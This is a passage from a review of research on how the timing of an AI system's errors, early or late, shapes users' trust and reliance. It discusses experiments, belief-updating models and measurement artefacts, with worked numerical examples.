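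### Reliability that rises or falls

A long decline in a system's accuracy gives people much more reason to change how they use it than a single error, which gives them little. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) had people judge whether images contained more blue or more orange squares, a hard task because the split was 51 to 49. Participants gave an answer, saw an automated aid's recommendation, and could then change their answer. For one group, the aid began at chance (50% accuracy) and improved by ten percentage points every 50 trials until it was always right. For the other group, it declined through the same steps. The analysis covered 40 people in each group.

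Participants rated their trust in the aid every ten trials. The ratings did not differ significantly between the groups or over time, even though by the end one group had a perfect aid and the other had a useless one. The stronger form of the view implies a large gap in trust by then.

The researchers measured how often people switched to the aid's answer when it disagreed with their own. People switched more over time if the aid was improving and less if it was declining. Neither trend was significant by itself, but the difference between them was. Over the whole session, the groups' switching rates did not differ significantly.

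Reliance appeared to follow the aid's recent performance, with no effect of its early performance, but this measure could produce the same pattern even if nobody learned anything about the aid. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time alone, and the aid's errors are unrelated to the person's. If the aid is right half the time, the person's first answer is correct in 70% of their disagreements, but if the aid is always right, that answer is wrong in all of them. People are probably less sure of their wrong answers, so they would switch to the accurate aid's answer more often, whatever they thought of the aid.

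That would also explain why trust stayed level while behaviour changed. Holland and colleagues suspect that participants lacked the feedback to judge even their own performance. In an earlier experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues, which had a similar design, trust declined in both groups, including the one whose aid was improving. Neither form of the view easily explains why people would lose trust in an improving system.

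In *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021) studied a system whose errors people could check for themselves. The 201 participants completed three sessions over a week. In each session they did two searches, each for the one house out of 12 that met a list of requirements. They could search by hand or ask the system for a suggestion, which they could check against the requirements. The system's suggestions were all right or all wrong within a session, and the eight groups covered every possible sequence of good and bad sessions.

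Trust recovered from a bad start. People who had one bad session followed by two good ones reported more trust after the second session than after the first, and still more after the third. Trust also fell significantly when a bad session followed a good one.

Tolmeijer and colleagues nevertheless conclude that first impressions are highly influential, partly because people with only one good session reported more trust on average if that session came first than if it came last. But they averaged ratings from all three sessions, and an unbiased learner would show the same pattern. Suppose such a learner starts from a Beta(2,2) prior and sees two right suggestions in the good session and two wrong ones in each of the others. If the good session comes first, the learner's estimates of the AI's accuracy after the three sessions are 0.67, 0.50 and 0.40, an average of 0.52. If it comes last, the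 estimates are 0.33, 0.25 and 0.40, an average of only 0.33 even though the final estimate is the same.

Some participants had a good session and then a bad one, others had the reverse, and both groups then had the same kind of third session. In the first search of that third session, 65% of those whose good session came second asked the system for help, compared with 58% of those whose good session came first. The difference is consistent with recent experience counting more, but with about 50 people in each group it could easily be chance.

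Among the participants who then received a correct suggestion, 10 of the 14 with the good start submitted it, compared with 9 of the other 17. This difference points towards primacy but rests on even fewer people. The best available comparison of later reliance therefore shows no clear order effect in either direction, although only a large effect would have been clear in groups this small.

### How far measurement explains the conflict

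People who react identically to early and late errors can produce three different results, depending on what researchers compare. Suppose two people each rate their trust ten times on a seven-point scale. Both start at 6, drop to 3 right after an error, and regain one point with each later rating. One sees the error just before the second rating and the other just before the tenth.

| Measure | Early error | Late error | Apparent result |
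|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate fall | 3 points | 3 points | Timing makes no difference |
| Average of all ratings | 5.4 | 5.7 | Early errors do more harm |
| Final rating | 6 | 3 | Late errors do more harm |

After three more good answers, both would be back at 6.

Studies of robots disagree about whether early or late failures damage trust more. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012), people worked with a robot whose reliability dropped at different points in a run. According to Ebinger and colleagues, late drops did more damage to trust as measured by a questionnaire after the run, whereas a second study found more damage from early drops when it added up changes in trust during the run. Ebinger and colleagues argue that the second method was biased because the total included the slow recovery from an early drop, but the run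 ended before researchers could record much of the recovery from a late one.

In *How the Timing and Magnitude of Robot Errors Influence Peoples’ Trust* (Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 2017), participants followed an interactive storyboard in which a robot did ten tasks, either correctly or with small or big errors. An emergency scenario then tested how much they trusted the robot. Bigger errors reduced trust more, and Freel and colleagues report that severe errors did more damage at the beginning than at the end. The timing of the measurement does not explain this result, because the test came after the last task, when a recency effect should have been easiest to find. Deciding whether to depend on a robot in an emergency may call for a different judgement from answering a questionnaire.

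| Study | Task | Errors | Measure | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freel and colleagues | Checking image classifications | One in 14, or none | Trust | Once, at the end | Slightly lower after a late error, mainly a severe one |
| Luebbers and colleagues | Watching a robot fetch parts | Two failures and two partial successes in six | Trust | Once, at the end | Lower after late failures |
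| Mesters | Estimating the colour of an image | 10% of trials | Trust and weight on advice | Advice: each trial; trust: time not reported | Trust lower after a late error; no difference in reliance |
| Ebinger and colleagues | Riding in an automated car | Two swerves | Fall in trust | Before and after the failure | No significant difference |
| Kahr and colleagues | Judging 14 legal cases | Occasional errors | Trust and reliance | Repeatedly | Trust fell and recovered in both; reliance fell only after early errors |
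| Holland and colleagues | Comparing colours | About 75 in 300 | Trust and switching | Every ten trials; each disagreement | No difference in trust; switching followed reliability |
| Tolmeijer and colleagues | Finding a house | Two in each bad session | Trust and use of suggestions | After each session; each search | Higher average trust after a good start, in some groups |
| Desai and colleagues | Working with a robot | Periods of low reliability | Trust | After each run | Lower after late drops |
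| Rossi and colleagues | Following a robot storyboard | Several in ten tasks | Trust in an emergency | At the end | Lower after severe early errors |

Differences in measurement can explain much of the conflict over trust, but not all of it. Late failures tend to look worse when trust is rated once at the end, early failures look worse when ratings are averaged, and the one direct comparison of immediate drops in trust found no clear difference. The kitchen experiment by Nourani and colleagues, like the storyboard study, found signs of primacy in judgements people made at the end. The colour-comparison experiment found no recency in trust, even though the two groups finished with aids of opposite quality. Its participants could not easily tell when the aid was wrong, whereas it was easy to see when a robot arm came back empty.

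Differences in measurement explain less of the conflict over reliance. None of these experiments showed that late errors reduce reliance more than early ones. Mesters found no significant difference, while both Kahr and colleagues and Kim, Yang and Zhang found that reliance fell more after early errors. The evidence therefore supports the stronger form of the view mainly for what people say about a system soon after it fails. The weaker form fits the recovery of trust and the results of the final house-hunting session, but it needs to be tested in a larger experiment where every group completes the same final block.

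## The view that order effects come from how people update and when they stop checking

On a third view, people have no fixed tendency towards primacy or recency, so the evidence for the two doesn't conflict. Both effects come from the same learning process, and which one appears depends on how much people revise their belief after each answer and whether they keep seeing answers.

### How the size of each revision decides the result

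A simple rule describes many kinds of learning. After each answer, the user moves their belief about the AI's accuracy part of the way towards the latest outcome:

new belief = old belief + step × (outcome − old belief)

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With a step of 0.2, a user who starts at 0.50 moves to 0.60 after a right answer or 0.40 after a wrong one.

The ideal learner who starts from Beta(2,2) also follows this rule, with a step that shrinks from 1/5 for the first answer to 1/24 for the twentieth. This exact rate gives every answer the same weight in the final belief, 1/24, and leaves the remaining 4/24 for the starting belief.

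Order effects appear when the step shrinks more slowly or more quickly than that. In the 20-answer example, with both users starting at 0.50 and *t* standing for the number of the answer, three different steps give these final beliefs:

| Step | Strong-first | Weak-first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(4 + *t*), the ideal learner | 0.67 | 0.67 | No order effect |
| 0.2 every time | 0.26 | 0.96 | Recency |
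| 0.5 × 0.7^(*t*−1) | 0.92 | 0.25 | Primacy |

With the constant step, the strong-first user's belief reaches 0.98 after 14 right answers, then drops to 0.26 over the six errors. The last six answers have 74% of the weight in the final belief, and the first six have 3%. With the fast-shrinking step, the first answer moves the belief halfway to the outcome, but the tenth moves it only 2% of the way. The strong-first user's belief is 0.93 when the errors begin, and the six errors together lower it by only 0.01. Here the first six answers have 69% of the weight, and the last six have 1%.

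As with any recency effect, a constant step is a mistake only if people have reason to think that the AI is stable.

### The belief-adjustment model

The best-known theory of this kind is the belief-adjustment model, which the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in 1992. They treat each revision as a small case of anchoring, in which the current belief is the anchor and the new evidence is the reason to move away from it. In symbols,

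*S*ₖ = *S*ₖ₋₁ + *w*ₖ × [*s*(*x*ₖ) − *R*]

where *S*ₖ is the belief after the *k*th piece of evidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, *s*(*x*ₖ) is how the person rates that piece, *R* is a reference point for comparison, and *w*ₖ is the weight of the adjustment.

The reference point depends on how people think about the evidence. In what Hogarth and Einhorn call evaluation, people ask whether each item counts for or against a claim, rate it from −1 to +1, and compare it with zero. People estimating a quantity, such as an average, compare each item with their current estimate instead.

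The weight depends on the current belief:

- If the evidence is at or below the reference point, *w*ₖ = *α* × *S*ₖ₋₁.
- If the evidence is above it, *w*ₖ = *β* × (1 − *S*ₖ₋₁).

The two constants are a person's sensitivity to negative evidence (*α*) and to positive evidence (*β*). The formulas produce what Hogarth and Einhorn call a contrast effect. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) write in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* that a stronger belief loses more to bad news and gains less from good news. So an error lowers a user's opinion of an AI system most when that opinion is high.

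Suppose a user evaluates a right answer as +1 and a wrong one as −1. A right answer then raises the belief by *β*(1 − *S*), and a wrong one lowers it by *αS*. If both sensitivities are 0.2, this is the constant-step rule in the table. Starting from 0.50, a right answer followed by a wrong one moves the belief to 0.60 and then 0.48. The reverse order moves it to 0.40 and then 0.52. The final beliefs differ by *α* × *β*, here 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, whatever the starting belief. With two conflicting answers, this version of the model always produces recency unless the user completely ignores good or bad evidence. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, order makes no difference.

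Wang, Zhang and Johnson (2000), in *Human Belief Revision and the Order Effect*, attribute the model's order effects to contrast, meaning that a wrong answer lowers belief in proportion to how high it was. But contrast cannot be enough to explain them, because the ideal learner shows it too. The difference is that the ideal learner becomes less sensitive as evidence builds up, while a person with fixed *α* and *β* reacts to the twentieth answer as strongly as to the first.

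Hogarth and Einhorn let the sensitivities fall over a long series, as people tire or lose interest. If they fall quickly enough, the result is primacy. The model also allows for people who wait until the end to form a judgement. They anchor on the first item and make a single adjustment for everything after it, which again favours the early evidence. For a mixture of good and bad evidence, the predictions are:

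| Evidence | Judgement after every item | One judgement at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Short series, simple items | Recency | Primacy |
| Short series, complex items | Recency | Recency |
| Long series | Towards primacy | Towards primacy |

When items are complex, people show recency even if they make only a single judgement at the end, because they cannot hold all the items in mind and so revise their opinion as they go. A series counts as long if it has roughly 17 items or more, so the 20-answer example would qualify.

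Older research fits the split between running and final judgements. *Number averaging behavior* (1970) cites Hendrick and Costantini's conclusion that primacy is likely mainly when people give one response at the end. Experiments that asked for a judgement after every item, or required people to recall the items, found recency. This casts some doubt on the suggestion by Luebbers and colleagues that regular ratings could counter recency in judgements of robots. If the ratings asked for a running opinion of the robot, the model predicts that they would encourage recency.

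### Tests of the model

Wang, Zhang and Johnson had 140 students play the commander of a naval ship and judge whether approaching aircraft were friendly. The students received two clues about each aircraft: whether it was on a commercial route and how it responded to a warning. After each clue, they rated the chance that the aircraft was friendly from 0 to 100. Before any training, the final rating averaged 41.9 when the reassuring clue came first and 50.8 when it came second, which is a recency effect.

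The students then practised on four blocks of 36 aircraft, with the right answer available after each. The recency effect remained after the first block but had disappeared after the third. Their ratings also tended to change less in response to each clue. The researchers attribute this to people holding their beliefs more confidently as they gain experience, and no longer overreacting to new evidence. On this account, people adjust their beliefs too much at first and make smaller adjustments with practice.

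Other experiments found that order effects persist after training. *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010) reports three experiments with a very similar aircraft task, and their results generally matched Hogarth and Einhorn's predictions. In *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993), the recency effect remained after training meant to help people understand the task, and it was larger when the conflicting items were further apart in value, as the model predicts.

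These experiments varied the order of clues about a single case, so they test the updating rule more than how people learn about a system over a session. A closer parallel is a task in which people guess which of two hidden boxes a series of coloured beads comes from. Each bead, like each AI answer, is evidence about the same unknown source. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* compares people's estimates after mirror-image series of eight beads. People gave more weight to the later beads, and the effect grew as the evidence became more lopsided. The same pattern also appeared in a model where people give too little weight to what they believed before each bead.

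If order effects come from people revising a belief one step at a time, they should be weaker when people see the whole record at once. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) showed people 24 records, each with eight successes and failures, and asked whether they would count on the next outcome being a success. One group learned that the records were stock-price predictions by AI models. The others saw the same records attributed to human forecasters or to dice. The analysis covered 810 people.

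When the AI's record was mostly successful, people counted on another success 56 percentage points more often than when every success and failure in that record was swapped. But reversing the order of a record, so that a run of successes came at the end instead of the beginning, barely changed the average response to the AI or to human forecasters. With dice, people were less willing to count on a success after recent successes, as if the dice were due for a failure.

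People do not seem to think that an AI's latest results are more informative than its earlier ones, at least for stock predictions. But an average near zero could also result from some people expecting a streak to continue and others expecting it to end. And a user who experiences six errors in a row may react differently from someone who reads about them in a list.

### Why the model is hard to refute

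A theory that can predict primacy, recency or neither will fit almost any result if researchers wait until they have seen the data to decide when people updated their beliefs. The belief-adjustment model reduces this freedom by linking its predictions to the task, but people do not always approach the task as expected. In *Adaptation to recent outcomes attenuates the lasting effect of initial experience*, for example, people inflating virtual balloons could have been evaluating each outcome or estimating the balloons' limits. They could also have revised their beliefs at every pump, at the end of each balloon, or sometimes one and sometimes the other.

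Freel and colleagues' image-checking task is just as ambiguous, because the model could explain either primacy or recency. People gave a single rating after 14 simple results, which should have produced primacy. But they also learned the right answer after every image, which may have led them to keep a running opinion and so produced recency.

Theories of this type also disagree about how the length of a series affects people's judgements. Hogarth and Einhorn expect a long series to push people towards primacy. Canic and Pachur (2014), in *Serial-position effects in preference construction*, simulated people who compare options one after another and keep a current favourite. Sizeable primacy appeared only when the series was fairly short or when the simulated people were very reluctant to drop their favourite. This makes it risky to assume that longer use of an AI system always favours first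 impressions, although choosing among several options differs from judging one system.

Researchers can test this theory by measuring people's steps before they see the sequence, as Biswas and colleagues did with their advance questions. The theory then predicts each person's results, and the later data can contradict that prediction.

### Conservative updating

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, 240 participants did three tasks in random order, with ten trials in each. The scripted AI was right 30% of the time at checking grammar, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures. On each trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. Whichever they chose, they then saw both the AI's answer and the correct one, and said how likely they thought the AI was to be right next time.

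Participants' beliefs moved 0.52 times as far as an ideal learner's would have, counting only the 3,430 updates that passed the researchers' strictest check on the advance answers. Looser checks gave 0.47 to 0.49. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the ideal steps were calculated from people's rough answers to two hypothetical questions, and noise in such answers usually makes a relationship look weaker than it is. Biswas and colleagues later found that stated beliefs did not change in two-thirds of the trials, which suggests that many people moved in occasional jumps rather than in steady half-steps.

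Conservative updating alone does not cause primacy, because people who are slow to revise a first impression are also slow to form one. Suppose a user counts every answer as half an answer. Fourteen right and six wrong answers then add 7 and 3 to a Beta(2,2) prior, which gives Beta(9,5) and a mean of 9/14, or about 0.64, whether the right or the wrong answers come first.

Whether there is any order effect depends on exactly what the user halves:

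| What the user halves | Strong-first | Weak-first |
|---|---|---|
| The weight of each answer | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| The distance the ideal learner would have moved | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| The step from their own current belief | 0.66 | 0.56 |

The second row shows the literal meaning of the 0.52 that Biswas and colleagues measured. The third row shows mild primacy because the later steps have become too small to make up for the early ones. The experiment does not show which row describes people best, because the researchers placed the AI's errors at random within each task instead of comparing a strong start with a weak one.

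Conservative updating makes a user's initial belief last longer. Suppose two users start at 0.80 and 0.20, and each holds that belief as firmly as if it rested on four answers. If both count the next 20 answers in full, they end at 0.72 and 0.62, a gap of 0.10. If they count each of those same answers as half, they end at 0.73 and 0.56, a gap of 0.17.

People carried beliefs about the AI from one task to the next. A belief that was 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted a starting belief 3.0 points higher in the next, or 4.3 points higher in a simpler regression. Some of this link could come from people who are optimistic about AI in every task, and the main analysis only partly removes such differences. The AI's actual accuracy provides better evidence because the order of the tasks was random. Accuracy on the previous task predicted the next starting belief when the analysis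 left out participants' earlier beliefs, but not when it included them. This is the expected pattern if the AI's performance changed people's opinion of it and they carried that opinion into the next task.

Biswas and colleagues treat any carryover as irrational on the grounds that the tasks are unrelated, which seems too strict. Participants were using one assistant, and someone who has just seen it fail at grammar has some reason to expect less of it on other tasks. How much less depends on how closely its abilities are correlated, which participants could not know. Whether or not the carryover is rational, it lets a bad first task influence the second, and conservative updating slows the correction.

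### What people miss when they stop using the AI

Everything so far assumes that people see every answer. Outside experiments, someone who has given up on an AI tool usually doesn't find out how it would have done on the next task. A user with bad early experiences may therefore hold a low opinion of the system for years, even if they correctly weighed all the evidence they saw.

People repeat what has worked and avoid what has not, so they keep choosing an option they overrate and discover their mistake, but avoid one they underrate and learn nothing more about it. This biases them against options that look worse at first than they are. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this bias the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one.

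In the 20-answer example with two ideal learners, each would get 55% of the questions right alone. Both start with a Beta(6,4) belief about the AI's accuracy, which gives an expected accuracy of 0.60. They consult the AI only while they expect it to do better than they would alone, and they see its answer only if they consult it. The weak-first user consults it once, sees an error and stops, because their estimate of its accuracy has dropped to 6/11, just under 0.55.

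| | Answers seen | Final belief | Final belief if they had seen all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-first | 1 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Strong-first | 20 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The gap looks like a bias towards early evidence, but both users have drawn the right conclusion from what they saw.

Bad luck alone can cause this, even if the AI never has a weak period. If many such users work with an AI that is right 70% of the time, with its errors falling at random, 30% give up after the first answer and 44% within 20 answers, although the system is better than they are. If they give each answer half as much weight, only 20% give up within 20 answers. Conservative updating looks like a defect when people see every outcome, but here it makes them less likely to abandon a good system too soon. Slower learning also reduced the bias in Denrell and March's models. However, slow learners also take longer to abandon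 a bad system.

Real users seldom stop so abruptly. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, a belief 10 points lower was associated with roughly 15% lower odds of letting the AI answer. But the bias remained when Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, extended the theory to people who choose an option less often when they think it inferior. They still correct their overestimates faster than their underestimates, because they collect more evidence about options they like.

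The hot stove effect explains lasting under-reliance after a weak start, because a user who stops consulting the AI can miss its later successes. It does not explain lasting over-reliance after a strong start, because a user who keeps consulting the AI should see its later errors. For over-reliance to last, the user has to stop checking whether the answers are right. If the strong-first user in this example stops checking after ten right answers, their belief stays at 16/20, or 0.80, instead of falling to 0.67, and they accept all six wrong answers at the end.

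People can also make up their minds before they have seen all the answers. *The Effects of Evidence Bounds on Decision-Making* describes models in which a person keeps a running total of the evidence for and against, with an upper and a lower limit. In one version, the person decides as soon as the total reaches a limit and ignores everything afterwards. In another, the total cannot go past a limit, but later evidence can move it back.

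Suppose the total rises by one for each right answer and falls by one for each wrong one, with limits at +4 and −4. In the first version, the strong-first user settles on a good opinion after four answers and the weak-first user settles on a bad one, which is a primacy effect. In the second version, the strong-first user reaches +4, gets no further credit for the next ten right answers, and ends at −2 after the six errors, while the weak-first user ends at +4. The second version therefore produces a recency effect with the same limits and answers. Without limits, both users would end at +8.

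### What should happen when everyone sees every outcome

Researchers can distinguish explanations based on missing evidence from those based on how people use evidence by making participants see the result of every answer.

| Mechanism | If people choose what to see | If everyone sees every outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Step stays constant | Recency | Recency |
| Step shrinks too fast | Primacy | Primacy |
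| Each answer counts as half | No order effect by itself | No order effect |
| User stops consulting the AI after early failures | Opinion too low after a weak start | No order effect |
| User stops checking answers after early successes | Opinion too high after a strong start | No order effect |
| User decides at a limit and ignores later answers | Primacy | Primacy |

Showing both users the same final block of answers would then help to separate the remaining mechanisms. With a constant step of 0.2, the gap of 0.71 between the two users in the first table shrinks to 0.08 after ten shared answers. With the fast-shrinking step, the gap is 0.68 and stays there, because new answers now have almost no effect. Recency effects from a constant step should therefore fade after a little shared experience, while primacy effects from a fast-shrinking step should last.

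The experiments on early and late errors fit this scheme only loosely. Avoidance could explain why primacy appeared in Nourani and colleagues' kitchen task, where people chose what to watch, but did not appear in the final ratings in Pesenti and colleagues' photograph task, where everyone saw every box. It also fits the recovery of reliance in Kahr and colleagues' legal cases, where people kept receiving advice whatever they thought of it. But the tasks differ in many other ways, and missed evidence cannot easily explain the harm from severe early errors in Rossi and colleagues' storyboard, where everyone went through the same ten tasks.

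A small change to Biswas and colleagues' design would test this more directly. Researchers could give participants an AI that starts out either strong or weak, and show half of each group its answer on every trial and the other half only when they let it answer. If avoidance is the main cause of lasting under-reliance, weak-first users should catch up with strong-first users when they see every answer, but not when they see only the answers they ask for.

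## Whether users can recognise the early errors

An early error can lower a user's opinion of an AI system only if the user notices it. Someone who asks an AI to name an unfamiliar beetle and gets the wrong species may well count the answer as a success. If noticing errors matters this much, the order of successes and errors should hardly affect users unless they can tell right answers from wrong ones, either because they know the subject or later learn the outcome.

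### Insect labels

Nourani, King and Ragan tested this prediction in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*. They showed people 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods, each with a label that supposedly came from an image classifier. Nineteen of the labels (47.5%) were right. An entomologist on the team wrote the labels and highlighted the parts of each picture she would have used to identify the animal, so the system's "explanation" looked sensible even when its label was wrong.

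The analysis covered 55 people with at least a year of university coursework in entomology and 56 novices, mostly computing students. About half of each group saw all the correct labels first, and the rest saw all the wrong ones first. Nobody told the participants which labels were right. After every five photographs, they rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

The order of correct and wrong labels changed average trust only among the trained participants. Those who saw the wrong labels first trusted the system less than any of the other three groups. Novices overestimated the system's accuracy whichever order they saw.

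As in the house-hunting experiment, average ratings are a poor measure of bias. Suppose an unbiased learner starts from a Beta(2,2) prior and spots every error. The learner's estimate of the AI's accuracy ends at 0.48 in either order, but its average over the eight ratings is 0.72 if the correct labels come first and 0.25 if the wrong ones do.

Between the first and last ratings, the unbiased learner's estimate falls by 0.30 when the correct labels come first and rises by 0.26 when the wrong labels come first. The trained participants matched only the fall. Of the 28 who saw correct labels first, 21 wrote that their trust had started high and dropped as the errors came. Of the 27 who saw wrong labels first, only 8 wrote that their trust had risen. Another 11 described strong distrust, and 5 said their trust had gone down, even though the last 19 labels were all correct. One participant noticed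 that the system "got much better towards the end" but had already given up on it because its mistakes were "too scandalous".

The trained participants' final estimates of accuracy were higher when the correct labels had come first, even though the cases were identical in both orders. Errors may count for more than successes, making trust quick to fall and slow to recover, but that can't fully explain this primacy effect. Someone who counted every error twice would end with the same lower opinion of the system in either order.

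The closing trust questionnaire gives weaker support. The effect of order across all participants just missed significance (p = 0.055), and it was not significantly larger among trained people than among novices (p = 0.149).

### Limits of the insect experiment

Nourani, King and Ragan compared existing groups rather than randomly assigning people to training. Computing students may think well of image classifiers for reasons unrelated to their knowledge of beetles. Participants rated their confidence in each label, but the researchers included that question to focus participants' attention, and the published results do not show how many wrong labels each group caught.

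The orders were also extreme. Few people would keep using a tool through 21 consecutive errors, and a sudden switch from always wrong to always right looks more like a repair than a run of luck. The system's overall accuracy was below 50%, so a trained person who could identify most of the animals unaided had little reason to rely on it in either order. Participants never had to accept a label or bet on one, so the difference in trust might not have changed their reliance, particularly if they had been free to choose how to use the predictions.

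### Obvious errors without an order effect

If only recognition mattered, the order of errors and successes should have a clear effect whenever the errors are obvious. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) used errors that almost anyone could see. Participants judged whether a simulated system had correctly drawn boxes around the human faces in each of 90 images. The system sometimes missed a face or boxed something else. Only 4 of 157 participants failed a check that required at least 75% accuracy on both the system's correct and incorrect results.

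Over three rounds of 30 images, the system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, fell from 90% to 70%, or stayed at 80%, so everyone saw 18 errors in total. People noticed the direction of change, but their trust at the end did not differ significantly between the three patterns. In the blurred-photograph experiment by Pesenti and colleagues, final ratings were also nearly the same in both orders. Recognising errors therefore does not seem to be enough to produce a lasting order effect, although a swing between 70% and 90% is much smaller than one between 0% and 100%.

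Changes in trust are harder to interpret because people's opinions of a system can drift during a session even if the system stays the same. In a follow-up study, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) kept the face detector's accuracy at 80% throughout, yet people thought it was less accurate in the third round than in the first. When they switched the task to classifying textbook passages, where the choice of relevant words was partly a matter of opinion, perceived accuracy rose. Such drift could explain some of the fall in trust among entomologists who saw correct labels first, and a group that saw correct and incorrect labels mixed together would have shown how much.

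### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

People who never learn the right answer can still compare the AI's answers with their own. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2018) had volunteers judge which of two boxes contained more dots, then hear the opinion of one of four virtual advisers. The half who received no feedback still valued the more accurate advisers. Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people treat their own confident answers as correct and trust advisers less for contradicting them.

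How well this works depends on how often the user is right. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the user is right with probability *a*, the AI is right with probability *b*, and their errors are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is

*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

If the AI's accuracy changes, the rate of agreement changes by only 2*a* − 1 times as much. For an AI that is right 30% of the time in a weak period and 90% of the time in a strong one, users would see the following:

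| User's own accuracy | Agreement in the weak period | Agreement in the strong period | Visible difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | None |
| 60% | 46% | 58% | 12 points |
| 80% | 38% | 74% | 36 points |
| 95% | 32% | 86% | 54 points |

A user who is guessing learns nothing about the AI's accuracy from whether it agrees with them, so the order of its more and less accurate periods cannot matter. This would explain why order made no difference to novices in the insect experiment. An expert sees nearly all of the change in accuracy.

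The formula fails when the user and the AI tend to make the same mistakes. Lu and Yin (2021) deliberately created this situation in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*. Their 301 participants read details of real speed dates and predicted whether one person wanted to see the other again. They then saw a model's prediction and gave a final answer, without ever learning the outcome.

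The first 20 dates were ones on which people in a pilot study had been confident and had mostly given the same answer. That majority answer was right 14 times and wrong 6 times. Each of the three models was also right 14 times, but on different dates:

| Model | Right majority answers it shared | Majority errors it corrected | Accuracy | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 | 70% | 100% |
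| Medium agreement | 11 of 14 | 3 of 6 | 70% | 70% |
| Low agreement | 8 of 14 | 6 of 6 | 70% | 40% |

The third model was more useful than the first because it caught every mistake the majority made. But someone sure of the majority answers would think the first model was perfect and the third was wrong more often than right.

The last ten dates and the model's predictions about them were the same for everyone. When the model contradicted their initial answer, people who had used the high-agreement model switched to its prediction more often than people who had used the low-agreement one. The difference was about half a standard deviation. High agreement increased reliance on wrong predictions as well as right ones.

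A user who is confident in a misconception could form a false first impression of an AI by counting its correct answers as failures. If several of these answers come early, a sequence that a researcher would call strong-first will seem weak-first to the user. An AI that shares the user's misconceptions will make an undeservedly good first impression. In both cases, the user's opinion of the AI may be badly wrong even if they give early and late evidence equal weight, because they have misjudged which answers were correct. Lu and Yin did not test whether early disagreements do more harm than late ones, because they varied how much people agreed with the model over all 20 dates, not when the disagreements came.

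Experts are exposed to this problem too. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises research showing that experienced radiologists are more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicts their first diagnosis, while novices are more easily misled by wrong advice. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), misleading advice reduced correct decisions from 51% to 34% among non-experts judging art, but only from 51% to 44% in a dermatology task for professionals. This suggests that expertise may give some protection, though the tasks were too different for a firm comparison. Experts may therefore notice more of an AI's real errors early on, but also reject some of its correct answers.

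Users who can't judge an AI's answers at all may rely on whether its outputs agree with each other. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people making decisions about used cars found it reassuring when an AI's separate outputs matched, even though the AI was right 75% of the time whether they matched or not.

### How easily a false impression gives way

In a second experiment, with 466 people, Lu and Yin announced the model's overall accuracy, either 50% or 80%, after the first 20 dates. Reliance in the final block then followed the announced accuracy, and earlier agreement with the model had no significant overall effect. The announced figure apparently displaced an impression built up over 20 cases, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that early experience fixes later reliance. Among people told that the model was 80% accurate, those who had agreed with it more still rated it as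 more competent and reliable, but they did not rely on it more.

A third experiment varied how confident people were when they agreed or disagreed with the model. Confident disagreement reduced reliance among people who had also felt sure when they agreed with the model. It made no significant difference among people who had agreed with the model mainly on questions they felt unsure about. Lu and Yin suggest that people who feel they lack expertise may not be alarmed enough when a model contradicts something they do know. This evidence is less secure because, to make the groups comparable, the researchers had to drop the quarter or so of the sample who had agreed with the model most.

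### Noticing an error and acting on it

People can also resist a bad answer without becoming more suspicious of its source. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, an assistant's record affected its later influence only when people had feedback. In one experiment, students discussed four questions with an assistant that was always right or always wrong. On a fifth question, the assistant disputed a correct answer they had been sure of. With feedback, it persuaded 67% of students if it had been right on the earlier questions and 21% if it had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which do not differ significantly.

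The students without feedback could tell good advice from bad to some extent. When the assistant disagreed with them in the first four conversations, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was arguing for the truth and 48% of the time if it was not. They rejected many false claims, but this did not make them warier in the fifth conversation. In an earlier experiment without feedback, students reported that the consistently wrong assistant made more mistakes than the consistently right one, yet the two were equally persuasive at the end. Even users who spot early errors may need confirmation before they change how they use a system.

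### When everyone knows about every error

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) almost entirely removed the problem of recognising errors. Its 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, guessed each time whether it would succeed, and saw the result. The tool failed on one, three or five diagrams, which were either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then saw a summary that included the percentage of errors.

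Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a $0.50 reward for each success. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the drawn price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding exactly what they think the chance is worth, so the bids measure reliance with money at stake. Participants did not see the results of their own attempts until the end.

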